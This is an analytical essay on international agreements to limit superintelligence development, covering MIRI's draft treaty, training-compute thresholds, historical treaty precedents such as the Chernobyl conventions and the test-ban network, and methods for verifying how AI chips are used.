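In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. The agreement has fifteen articles, nearly all with notes on the treaties that served as models. Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so.

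An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if they both agreed. The Council would set policy and the budget, appoint a Director-General and approve short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. The Director-General would oversee a Coalition Technical Body, which would track AI chips, check how their owners use them and keep the technical rules up to date. Either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

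This arrangement suits China and the United States, the two governments whose consent matters most, but it also lets each of them block short-notice inspections of its own sites, because those inspections need unanimous approval. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries use their own intelligence agencies to verify compliance and by giving inspectors continuing access to declared facilities.

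MIRI has also published a version with quite different institutions, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book. Its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority can order an inspection. All the parties meet in a conference where each has one vote. The limits on training are the same. So even one organisation has not settled on a single institutional design, which is what Wilkinson and colleagues want states to decide first.

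### The limits on training

Both versions regulate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Researchers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP. The November draft sets two main thresholds:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
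| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. The reason is that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit by mid-2025 and had released many of them for anyone to download. Inspectors can't recall those models, but they may be able to stop companies from improving them much.

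Sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips running at full speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A developer with 100,000 of these chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. Parties would therefore have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities within 120 days.

The drafters would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training computation, which is fairly easy to measure. They set the threshold for the ban slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. One of these, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

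A computation cap like this goes out of date while the draft treaty awaits adoption. The drafters cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model about as capable as DeepSeek-V3 within a year of publication. Finke (2026) similarly argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computation doesn't pause AI development, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models trained below it.

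The draft agreement would let the Director-General lower a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The agreement would also prohibit some research on making training more efficient, which should slow those gains. But these provisions would apply only once the agreement takes effect, so until then somebody has to keep revising the text, which no government has adopted.

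Drafters could reduce this problem by writing a formula into the text. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, divided by three for every year since 2025, would fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. The formula would fail if progress came in jumps, as it sometimes does. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A formula also wouldn't help if developers no longer needed large training runs. The drafters saw early signs of this in 2025, in models that perform better by doing more computation when they answer a question.

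### Changing the agreement and leaving it

The Council could amend the main articles as soon as its members agreed, which might take only days because there are just two of them. Other parties could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not vote. They would therefore be joining an agreement that the United States and China could rewrite without them. American senators might also hesitate to approve a treaty that a later president could change without asking them. In MIRI's other version, every party must accept an amendment, although one that the council recommends passes if nobody rejects it within 90 days.

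The November draft has no end date. A party could withdraw if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, which is standard wording in arms control. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other parties could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

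The drafters acknowledge that these conditions go beyond those they found in earlier treaties. It is hard to imagine either the United States or China promising to dismantle its AI industry as a condition of leaving. Finke, who assumes a similar limit on training, recommends a notice period of only four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken so far. Members could then leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Drafters can offer both a long notice period, which protects members from one another, and a short one, which protects them from outsiders, but governments will have to decide which danger worries them more.

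The drafters also leave the precise definition of an AI chip and much of the detail on monitoring to annexes that nobody has written, and they describe many of their numbers as guesses. None of the fifteen articles, as described in MIRI's *Summary*, sets conditions for entry into force. This is a serious gap in an agreement meant for rapid adoption, since ratification can take years.

### A destination without a timetable

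The drafters concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI answers that many policies lack political will until they suddenly gain it, and that a near miss, popular pressure or a better understanding of the dangers among policymakers could bring rapid change. This is a fair reason to prepare, but it doesn't make such a change likely, because policies that never became popular also lacked political will at the start.

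*An International Agreement* therefore adds its hypothetical six-stage route. The first two stages consist of the joint declaration, the disclosures and early research on verification. In the third, the United States and China negotiate limits and test ways to check how the other uses its chips. The agreement takes effect in the fourth. The fifth is for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the sixth for building it safely.

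No stage has a date, and nothing prohibits a dangerous training run until the fourth, so the pathway is open to the same objection as the UN advisers' plan. Its advantage is that negotiators would start the third stage with a detailed text. In the notes to its other version, MIRI recommends against taking smaller steps first, because it thinks the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

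### An earlier treaty that left inspection for later

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a shorter text. It would also prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to follow their own countries' safety regulations. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, and each would prepare and test plans for halting dangerous development quickly.

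Unlike the MIRI draft, this treaty has a rule on entry into force. It would take effect 60 days after the second ratification. This low threshold could save years, but it would let any two countries bring the treaty into force, even if neither had an AI developer. A better rule would require only the United States and China to ratify.

The treaty would also take effect without an inspectorate. Its parties would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate in good faith over independent inspections and an agency to verify compliance. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly suggest putting off the hardest questions. The ban could be legally binding within months, when talks on how to check it had barely started.

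One of the treaty's definitions counts only 32-bit operations, but developers do much of their training with less precise arithmetic. Read literally, it would let a company avoid the limit by training in a 16-bit format. MIRI's draft closes this loophole by converting operations to a 16-bit standard or counting all operations in the format used, whichever gives the higher total. Finding mistakes like this is a good reason to publish drafts early, because it takes little effort now and negotiators might miss them during a crisis.

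### The Chernobyl conventions

The response to the Chernobyl accident is the best evidence that governments can conclude a treaty within months. The reactor, in the Soviet Union, exploded on 26 April 1986. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to have experts draft two agreements, one on warning other countries about an accident and the other on helping a country after an accident. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and adopted both texts by consensus.

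The agency's General Conference adopted the conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, the one on early notification entered into force on 27 October and the one on assistance the following February. The notification convention could take effect so quickly because only three states had to consent, and they could do so by signing. Other states could apply it provisionally.

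The experts had plenty of earlier work to draw on. The IAEA had had a plan for arranging emergency assistance since 1959, and in 1967 it circulated model agreements for countries wanting to help one another. It issued guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents and exchanging information in 1985, so each convention had a recent counterpart. The assistance convention's preamble mentions the agency's guidelines, while the notification convention's refers more generally to the usefulness of existing arrangements between countries. The IAEA later published a working draft of each convention in the same volume as guidelines on emergency assistance.

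This earlier work probably saved time, but it had not persuaded governments to act. The model agreements had been available for 19 years, and some European countries had signed agreements with one another from 1977, but there was no worldwide treaty until after a reactor exploded. In the IAEA's record of the special session that considered the conventions, one delegate regretted that it took a major accident to reach even a preliminary consensus, but was encouraged that the experts had put aside even major differences once the need was clear.

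The obligations were also light. A country that has an accident must promptly warn others that the radiation could affect, and a country asked for help must say whether it can provide any. Neither convention limits how countries build or run reactors. According to the IAEA, the group of experts working on a reactor safety convention first met in May 1992, six years after the accident, although they too had a draft document on safety principles to build on. Chernobyl is therefore better evidence that governments could quickly agree to report serious AI incidents than that they could quickly agree to limit AI training.

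### The Kigali Amendment

Wilkinson and colleagues' main example of an off-the-shelf treaty is the Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons. These chemicals, used in refrigerators and air conditioners, replaced substances that damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The United States led the writing of a complete draft years before governments adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016, and Wilkinson and colleagues credit this draft with speeding up the final agreement.

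The United States, Canada and Mexico first proposed an amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2009. For the next six years, some key governments were unwilling to agree to one, and having a text did not change this. Once those governments were willing, the parties agreed in November 2015 to work towards an amendment and adopted it 11 months later, in October 2016. It took effect in January 2019.

The draft probably shortened those 11 months, but it is hard to tell by how much. Governments had written the original Montreal Protocol in nine months. By 2015 they had been discussing HFCs for years, and the protocol already had a secretariat, reporting rules and a fund to help developing countries comply. Any of these could explain much of the speed. An AI treaty would have none of them unless governments set them up first.

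Bargaining also changed the terms. Under the final amendment, most developing countries freeze their use of HFCs from 2024, while India and several others have until 2028. A draft can't settle such terms in advance, because they depend on which trades each country will accept. Wilkinson and colleagues note that informal discussions took place alongside the official HFC talks so that countries could explore ideas without committing themselves.

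An AI treaty would require harder bargains. The MIRI drafters admit that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead in AI. China might still object that a shared limit on training leaves the United States with far more chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. The drafters suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for nuclear material. They leave it to the negotiators to decide who else should join the Council.

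Some detailed drafting is useful before governments are ready to bargain. Negotiators will need definitions, inspection procedures and a list of options, and drafters can prepare these beforehand. The bargain will probably concern a few numbers and privileges, such as the size of the limit, who sits on the Council and how long any country may delay. Drafters can leave these blank and explain what would follow from each choice.

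Who writes the text also matters. Governments proposed the HFC amendment and the IAEA issued the nuclear guidelines, so both precedents began with official standing that MIRI lacks. MIRI describes the people who wrote its *Tentative Draft* as "not well-versed in international law", and its texts bind nobody. These precedents are therefore only indirect evidence that drafts by outsiders save time. Such a draft would be more useful if American and Chinese officials separately marked what they could never accept, which they could do without committing either government. The new US-China dialogue would be a better place to compare the results than the UN's Global Dialogue, which Wilkinson and colleagues suggest, because most UN members have no leading developer to restrain.

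### How much time a ready text could save

A ready text helps most with the negotiations. After Chernobyl, just over four months passed between the board's decision and the adoption of the conventions, and the HFC amendment took 11 months from the decision to pursue it. Negotiating a well-prepared text might therefore take 4 to 12 months, though that may be optimistic for an AI treaty with intrusive inspections.

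| Phase | Without a ready text | With a ready text |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for willing governments | No upper limit | Little or no change |
| Negotiating the text | Usually 9 months to 3 years | Perhaps 4 to 12 months |
| Ratification and entry into force | Immediate to almost 5 years; the test ban is still waiting | A few months if the text requires few ratifications and national votes are quick |
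| From entry into force to first inspections | About 1 month to 5 years | Little change |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about six years and eight months from first talks to full inspections. If a text drafted in advance had cut the negotiations from three years to six months, the total would have been a little over four years. If the treaty had also taken effect within six months of adoption, the total would have been three years, including two for inspectors' preparations.

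If the United States and China became willing to make a treaty in January 2029, full inspections would begin in September 2035 on the original timetable. With the ready text and quick entry into force, they would begin in January 2032, more than three and a half years earlier. That might still be too late, because it is close to Kwa's date for the near-complete automation of AI research.

Drafters can't control the national politics that ratification partly depends on, but they can prepare the domestic laws that a treaty needs. The United States passed its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, a year after the convention took effect. The American government would need a similar law before it could enforce an AI treaty's training limit against private companies, so a useful package would include a draft bill for each major country as well as the treaty.

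Drafting a treaty early helps least with inspections. A draft can settle some questions that the IAEA had to work out after its treaty was in force, and the MIRI draft gives specific numbers, such as access to a suspicious site within 24 hours and up to 20 such visits to a country each year. But someone still has to recruit the inspectors and find out whether they can tell a permitted use of 100,000 chips from a prohibited one.

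## Verification methods and inspection bodies built before a treaty

Even if an AI treaty became binding within a year, inspectors would still need verification methods that work, and engineers have not finished inventing them. More money would speed this up only to a point, because engineers have to build a device, let attackers try to defeat it, fix the flaws they find and test it again. New chips take years to design and more years to outnumber the old ones. Two rival governments that want a data centre they both trust will each insist on watching its construction.

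Verification may therefore set a minimum for L. Suppose the treaty takes one year to negotiate and ratify, and the verification methods take four years to develop. If governments start both when they become willing, the lag is four years, and finishing the treaty sooner doesn't shorten it. If the engineers had started three years earlier, the lag would be one year. In general, if the treaty takes N years, the methods take V years and the engineers have a head start of H years, the lag is N or V − H, whichever is larger. Having a treaty text ready in advance saves time only while N is larger than V − H.

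### What inspectors could use now and what takes years

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that governments could probably verify many agreements on AI even if they had to do so very soon. They also found that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. Governments could still verify agreements sooner because access can often replace technology. For example, an inspector who is allowed to walk around a data centre needs far less equipment than one who has to check it from abroad.

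Counting chips is the simplest method that could start at once. Inspectors visit a data centre, compare the number of chips with what the operator has declared, and install cameras to check that no chips leave. This shows where the chips are, but not what they are doing. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes also need little new technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that methods relying on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, although this would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

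Inspectors could learn more about what chips are doing by restricting the connections between them. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could make this possible in under two years. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out only short pieces of text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 H100 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

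The worked example uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. A group of chips answering questions needs to transfer about 85 kilobytes a second. A group taking part in a covert training run would need about 13 megabytes a second, even if developers made communication 10,000 times more efficient. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second would let the chips keep answering questions but slow such training about a hundredfold. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so operators would need occasional supervised bursts of fast transfer. The limit might also stop the chips from generating images and video. Inspectors would have to lower it if developers found ways to train with even less communication.

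A trusted data centre is one of the projects that Scher and Thiergart say must start early. If an operator declares that its chips spent a month answering customers' questions, inspectors could rerun a sample of the work and compare the results. But no company will hand its model to a foreign government, so the rerun has to happen somewhere both sides consider secure. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes one design, in which the operator's machines first produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that identify data without revealing it. The neutral data centre uses these codes to confirm that the operator supplied the true data, and the inspectors see only whether the work followed the rules.

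Such a facility might need a new building in a neutral country. Both governments would also need to be confident that no company that made its chips, memory or other parts had hidden a weakness in them. Scher and Thiergart think this could take years of collaboration.

Their other early projects include tracking existing chips and chip production, and protecting model weights from theft. They also want work to begin on secure processors that monitor an AI chip from inside a tamper-proof case. The table combines their estimates with one for meters built into the chips themselves, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes from Onni Aarne and colleagues.

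| Method | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | None, if inspectors have access |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including the time to replace older chips |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
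| Data centre that both sides trust | Possibly years of joint work |
| Built-in meters that count a chip's operations | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread |

If leading chipmakers began work on meters in January 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That is slower than Scher and Thiergart's estimate for more secure chips, and nobody has enough experience to say which estimate is more accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance* also points out that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature.

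The minimum L depends on how much AI use governments want to allow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that if every relevant chip is in a monitored facility, inspectors can always cut the power. They don't need a sophisticated sensor to confirm that a chip is off. A crude ban could therefore start quickly if governments accepted the loss of the AI services running on those chips. A regime that lets companies keep earning money from their chips and protect their secrets needs verification methods that take longer to develop. Governments are much more likely to accept such a regime, so slow research could delay W as well as L.

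### Prototypes in 2026

In November 2026 one method passed an early laboratory test. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training and sometimes missed training that was disguised in ways the examples didn't include. Kimpson's software learned only from the permitted work, which was answering questions and sitting idle, and flagged everything else. On the test day Kimpson hid bursts of training among the permitted work. The software caught all 188 complete bursts, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

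The weak point is the recording of permitted work that inspectors make at the start. If they leave out a permitted activity, the software usually raises constant alarms, so they notice the mistake. But an operator could secretly train a model during the recording, so that the software treats training as normal. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training (a minute and a half in total) to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the software completely missed one kind of hidden training. Inspectors would therefore need close control of the chips while they made the recording.

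A treaty would also have to cover far larger systems. Kimpson used one chip and a model about 2,400 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and did not test the detector against an operator who adjusts the disguise to fool it.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that this kind of check was less than two years away. Two years later, Kimpson could find no earlier experiment that had tried it with sensors outside the chip. The estimate may have been right about how much work was needed, but few people were doing the work. An account of a meeting of verification researchers, *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes the field as tiny and short of talent and funding. If a two-year project goes unfunded until governments want the result, they will still have to wait two years for it.

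Another design monitors a data centre's cables instead of its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that intercepts everything entering or leaving the data centre and sends inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each record. The operator keeps the records. Inspectors can later pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to submit the matching records to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record, however much data had passed through the cables.

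Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The designers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which a single foundation or government agency could pay for. The device would make it hard to smuggle out the results of secret work, but it wouldn't stop the work itself, and it does nothing about undeclared data centres.

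Engineers are now moving from single chips to racks. Amodo, the hardware firm that hosted Kimpson's chip, is building a pilot system that reruns declared work on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes the results, including the failures. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, and neither gives a date for a finished system. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop verification tools, in a letter of 28 July 2026 quoted in tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*.

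Some checks could use products already on sale. Confidential computing, a security feature of recent Nvidia chips, lets one party run agreed code on another's private data and see only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this together. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks governments and companies could build a first verification system this way, but says it would be foolhardy to assume it could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. He expects a more robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. An early system might therefore be good enough for regulators to check domestic companies, but not for rival governments to check each other.

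### A timetable for registering chips

Finding and registering chips is a separate job from checking their use. An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a deadline for each size of cluster. It assumes that an H100 runs at its full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the draft agreement's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 2.8 hours.

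| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For most cluster sizes, the deadline falls at about the time a cluster could finish a prohibited run begun on day 1. Starting with the largest clusters is also practical, because they are the easiest to find and contain most of the chips. Real training is less efficient than the table assumes, which gives the authorities some margin. If chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed, a cluster of 100 needs about 290 days instead of 117.

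The largest clusters are an exception, because governments can't expect to find them in time if they start looking on the day the agreement takes effect. The drafters therefore want governments to know the location of every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents before that day. They also want staff to be ready by then, and the facilities that will receive relocated chips to be equipped. This work has to start much earlier than day 1 of the timetable.

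The schedule also assumes that each cluster works alone. A government could link 100 clusters of 100 chips each and reach the limit in 1.2 days, if linking them caused no loss of speed, but it would not have to register any of them until day 100. Long-distance training is somewhat slower, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a state that wants to cheat would find the penalty acceptable. They give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each and suppose that splitting the work adds 30% to the cost.

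Another problem is the draft's lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. A cluster of 100 chips could reach that limit in about 12 days, almost three months before the cluster's registration deadline. If improving an existing model is the main danger, the deadlines for small clusters are far too late. The drafters could shorten the deadlines, but they doubt that authorities can find small clusters that quickly. In the appendix, they expect the search for the smallest ones to last two years, well past the main text's 120-day deadline for moving them.

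### What a delay costs

If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years. A regime that starts three years late would have to monitor clusters 27 times smaller to stop developers from building the same system in the same time. A job that once needed 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 3,700, and one that needed 1,000 would need 37.

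The result is absurd at the bottom of the table, where a cluster of 16 chips shrinks to 0.6 of a chip. A single H100, which would never have to be registered under the timetable, could do in about 14 months the work that the original limit was meant to prevent. Hardware also gets cheaper, by about 1.3 times a year at the rate Scher and Thiergart cite. Combined with the smaller number of chips needed, this would cut the cost of the same capability about 59-fold over the three years, from $500,000 for the 16-chip cluster to less than $9,000.

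Small clusters are also much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that if nobody is trying to hide them, inspectors can find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. That is only one analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that deliberately hid its data centres might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

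If the compute needed for a task falls threefold each year, a task that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 10,000 in just over two years. An outsider could then no longer rely on satellites to find the site. AI may shorten this period by speeding up algorithmic progress. If algorithms now improve three times as fast as before, which Cotra's calculation allows, the compute needed would fall 27-fold in one year and reach the 10,000 threshold in about eight months.

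Delay harms some verification methods more than others. A meter or sensor on a registered chip works as well in a small cluster as in a large one. Tracking new chips also remains practical, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Delay most hinders the search for chips that have already disappeared. If inspectors tracked all new chips from the factory, they would need to do that search only once, when the agreement began.

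A chip register is probably the most urgent of the early measures. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many more, but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. The MIRI drafters estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A register begun now could not recover these chips, but it would make it harder to hide more.

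Governments can also avoid making verification harder. *An International Agreement* urges them to avoid building covert data centres and to share the locations of large ones with other countries that have advanced AI. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, where no government would want foreign inspectors. These measures require no new inventions, but they do require governments to give up some secrecy before they know whether there will be a treaty.

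### How scientists prepared to monitor a test ban

Scientists began preparing to monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests long before governments were ready to negotiate one. The forerunner of the Conference on Disarmament created the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976, after Sweden proposed it. Its members, who included American and Soviet seismologists, had to work out how countries could pool their earthquake records to detect underground explosions, but did not have to decide whether a ban was desirable.

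The group then tried out its ideas in three international tests. In the first, in 1984, seismic stations mainly exchanged summary measurements, and in the second, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings. The third test began in January 1995, ran continuously and used an experimental data centre near Washington. By then governments were negotiating the treaty, and the test became the prototype for its monitoring system. The experts had started work more than 17 years before serious negotiations began in January 1994.

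When the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, the countries that signed it set up a preparatory commission in Vienna to build the monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. More than 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories now work. The network monitors for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the atmosphere, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, when many stations were still missing.

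The preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the best precedent for building verification in advance. It also shows that a standing body can survive for decades without a treaty in force. Member states fund its budget of roughly $130 million a year. Its staff analyse new data every day, which keeps their skills current, and its stations help to provide tsunami warnings, which gives governments another reason to keep funding it.

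But the commission can't send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. Its staff have held large practice inspections, in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, but these require an invitation from the host country. This part of the work also has the weakest funding. From 2001, the George W. Bush administration, which opposed ratification, refused for years to pay for on-site inspection preparations, though it kept supporting the monitoring stations.

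AI inspectors would depend on access to sites much more than seismologists who monitor nuclear tests do. Seismic stations can detect an underground test in another country, but a training run produces no comparable signal. Satellites may reveal a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering questions. A permanent AI body could therefore copy the test-ban network most easily when locating data centres and tracking chip production. It would need permission to enter the data centres to check how operators use the chips.

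Amodo cites a smaller precedent that did involve entry, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured a nuclear explosion at each. Two years later, after adding new verification rules, the governments brought into force a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The end of the Cold War explains much of their willingness to do so, but the experiment shows that rivals can test inspection methods on each other's territory before a binding treaty requires inspection. For AI, each country could open one data centre running a harmless model and let the other side's engineers install their sensors and try to detect a training run hidden there as a test.

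### Interim and permanent bodies for AI

In *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) proposed that charitable foundations set up an international body without waiting for governments to agree. It would employ 50 to 60 experts in one place for three years and cost tens of millions of dollars, after which it could become part of the UN. Their main precedent is Ted Turner's gift of $1 billion to UN causes in 1997, when the United States was withholding its dues. Foundations can act faster than a conference of 193 states, and the sum is small by the standards of the AI industry.

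The proposed institution would help governments write compatible AI laws, coordinate technical standards and support research in the public interest, but it would not inspect anything. Its closest work to verification would be a prototype system for licensing and registering AI models, along with tools to detect harmful uses. The UN has since created its scientific panel and dialogue, which do some of the same work. A new interim body would now be more useful if it tested verification devices, trained inspectors and kept a register of chips and large data centres.

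An AI inspectorate built before a treaty might struggle to keep the people it needed. A three-year grant of $30 million would cover a staff of 55 at about $180,000 per person a year, including offices and travel, and leading AI companies pay experienced engineers far more. Such a grant suits a short project better than a career, so the experts might leave just before governments wanted them. Without access, the inspectorate could also have staff but nothing to inspect while the technology changed, like the IAEA's early safeguards division.

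Foundations can't provide legal authority or political neutrality either. Harris and Deb accept that any such institution would need checks on its funders' power. China would have little reason to admit inspectors paid by American foundations, and American companies could refuse them too. An interim body could still develop methods that official inspectors would later use, which would shorten L even if no foreign government admitted the body's own staff.

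National AI institutes have a better chance of getting access, at least at home. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give these institutes formal responsibility for responding to a crisis and the money to do it, instead of leaving them to advise and monitor. The institutes already test advanced models, so their staff have current skills and regular work. But the British institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, who are not legally required to take part. Naming the institute as the lead agency would not by itself change this. The institute would also need a legal right to information and entry, separate from any power to order a shutdown.

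Domestic regulation could give verification experts steady work, as seismic data does for the test-ban staff. Many of the methods in Scher and Thiergart's survey would also help a government enforce its own laws. Harack adds that companies might pay for verification to prove to a customer that they had deleted its data or used a particular model. An inspectorate that did such work every week would find its mistakes before a treaty depended on it. It would learn less about an opponent with a state's resources, which is why Lucid's government-funded attackers are useful.

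A national institute can't inspect a rival's data centres, so the United States and China would still have to build something together. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that suspicions over access, verification and security could disrupt such talks. The shortage of Chinese experts may be just as serious, since mainland China has almost no researchers working on verification for AI treaties, according to *all hands on deck*. Soviet seismologists helped design and test the methods for monitoring a nuclear test ban. Without similar involvement, Chinese officials might first see an AI sensor when Americans ask to install it.

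Inspection rules for AI can draw on existing treaties. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and used the findings to recommend a three-layer inspection system for AI. It deliberately did not address whether the United States and China would accept such a system.

If the two countries ran a joint trial, inspectors would have access only to the agreed sites. Either government could end the trial when it became inconvenient, perhaps just as a company was preparing its most dangerous training run. The inspectors could report the refusal, which would itself be a warning, but they would have no right to enter.

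## Emergency powers held in reserve and the triggers that activate them

Governments could grant inspectors a right of entry in advance, for use only in an emergency. This would be a dormant capacity, which is a power, procedure or body that exists beforehand but acts only when something activates it. To design one, governments have to settle what the power is, who holds it, what triggers it and when it ends. Without an agreed trigger, they will be arguing about whether to act during the crisis, and if they don't settle when the power ends, a temporary measure can last for decades.

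Emergency powers held in reserve could take effect in days rather than years, because governments would already have done the negotiating and legislating. Governments would still have to be willing to create these powers, but they may accept a conditional limit sooner than an immediate one. A government that thinks dangerous AI is thirty years away can promise to pause if certain warning signs appear, because it doesn't expect to have to keep the promise. Governments with very different timelines could therefore sign the same agreement. But a government that never expected to pause may refuse when the signs appear.

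### Proposals for AI

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. National AI safety institutes would set a threshold for training compute. Developers of models above it would face audits, including tests during training at intervals the institutes approve. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development was paused.

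Under this design, crossing the compute threshold triggers only scrutiny, and a pause requires a separate finding about risk. The institutes can therefore set the threshold low without stopping much harmless work. But the proposal doesn't define unacceptable risk, explain what happens if institutes disagree, or limit the length of a pause.

Chatham House's Wilkinson and colleagues want each government to prepare domestic contingency powers that would take effect automatically under conditions it had defined in advance. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict how those companies operate AI systems, and activate international channels such as intelligence sharing. Wilkinson and colleagues leave the choice of conditions to each government and suggest adding AI to national risk registers as a first step.

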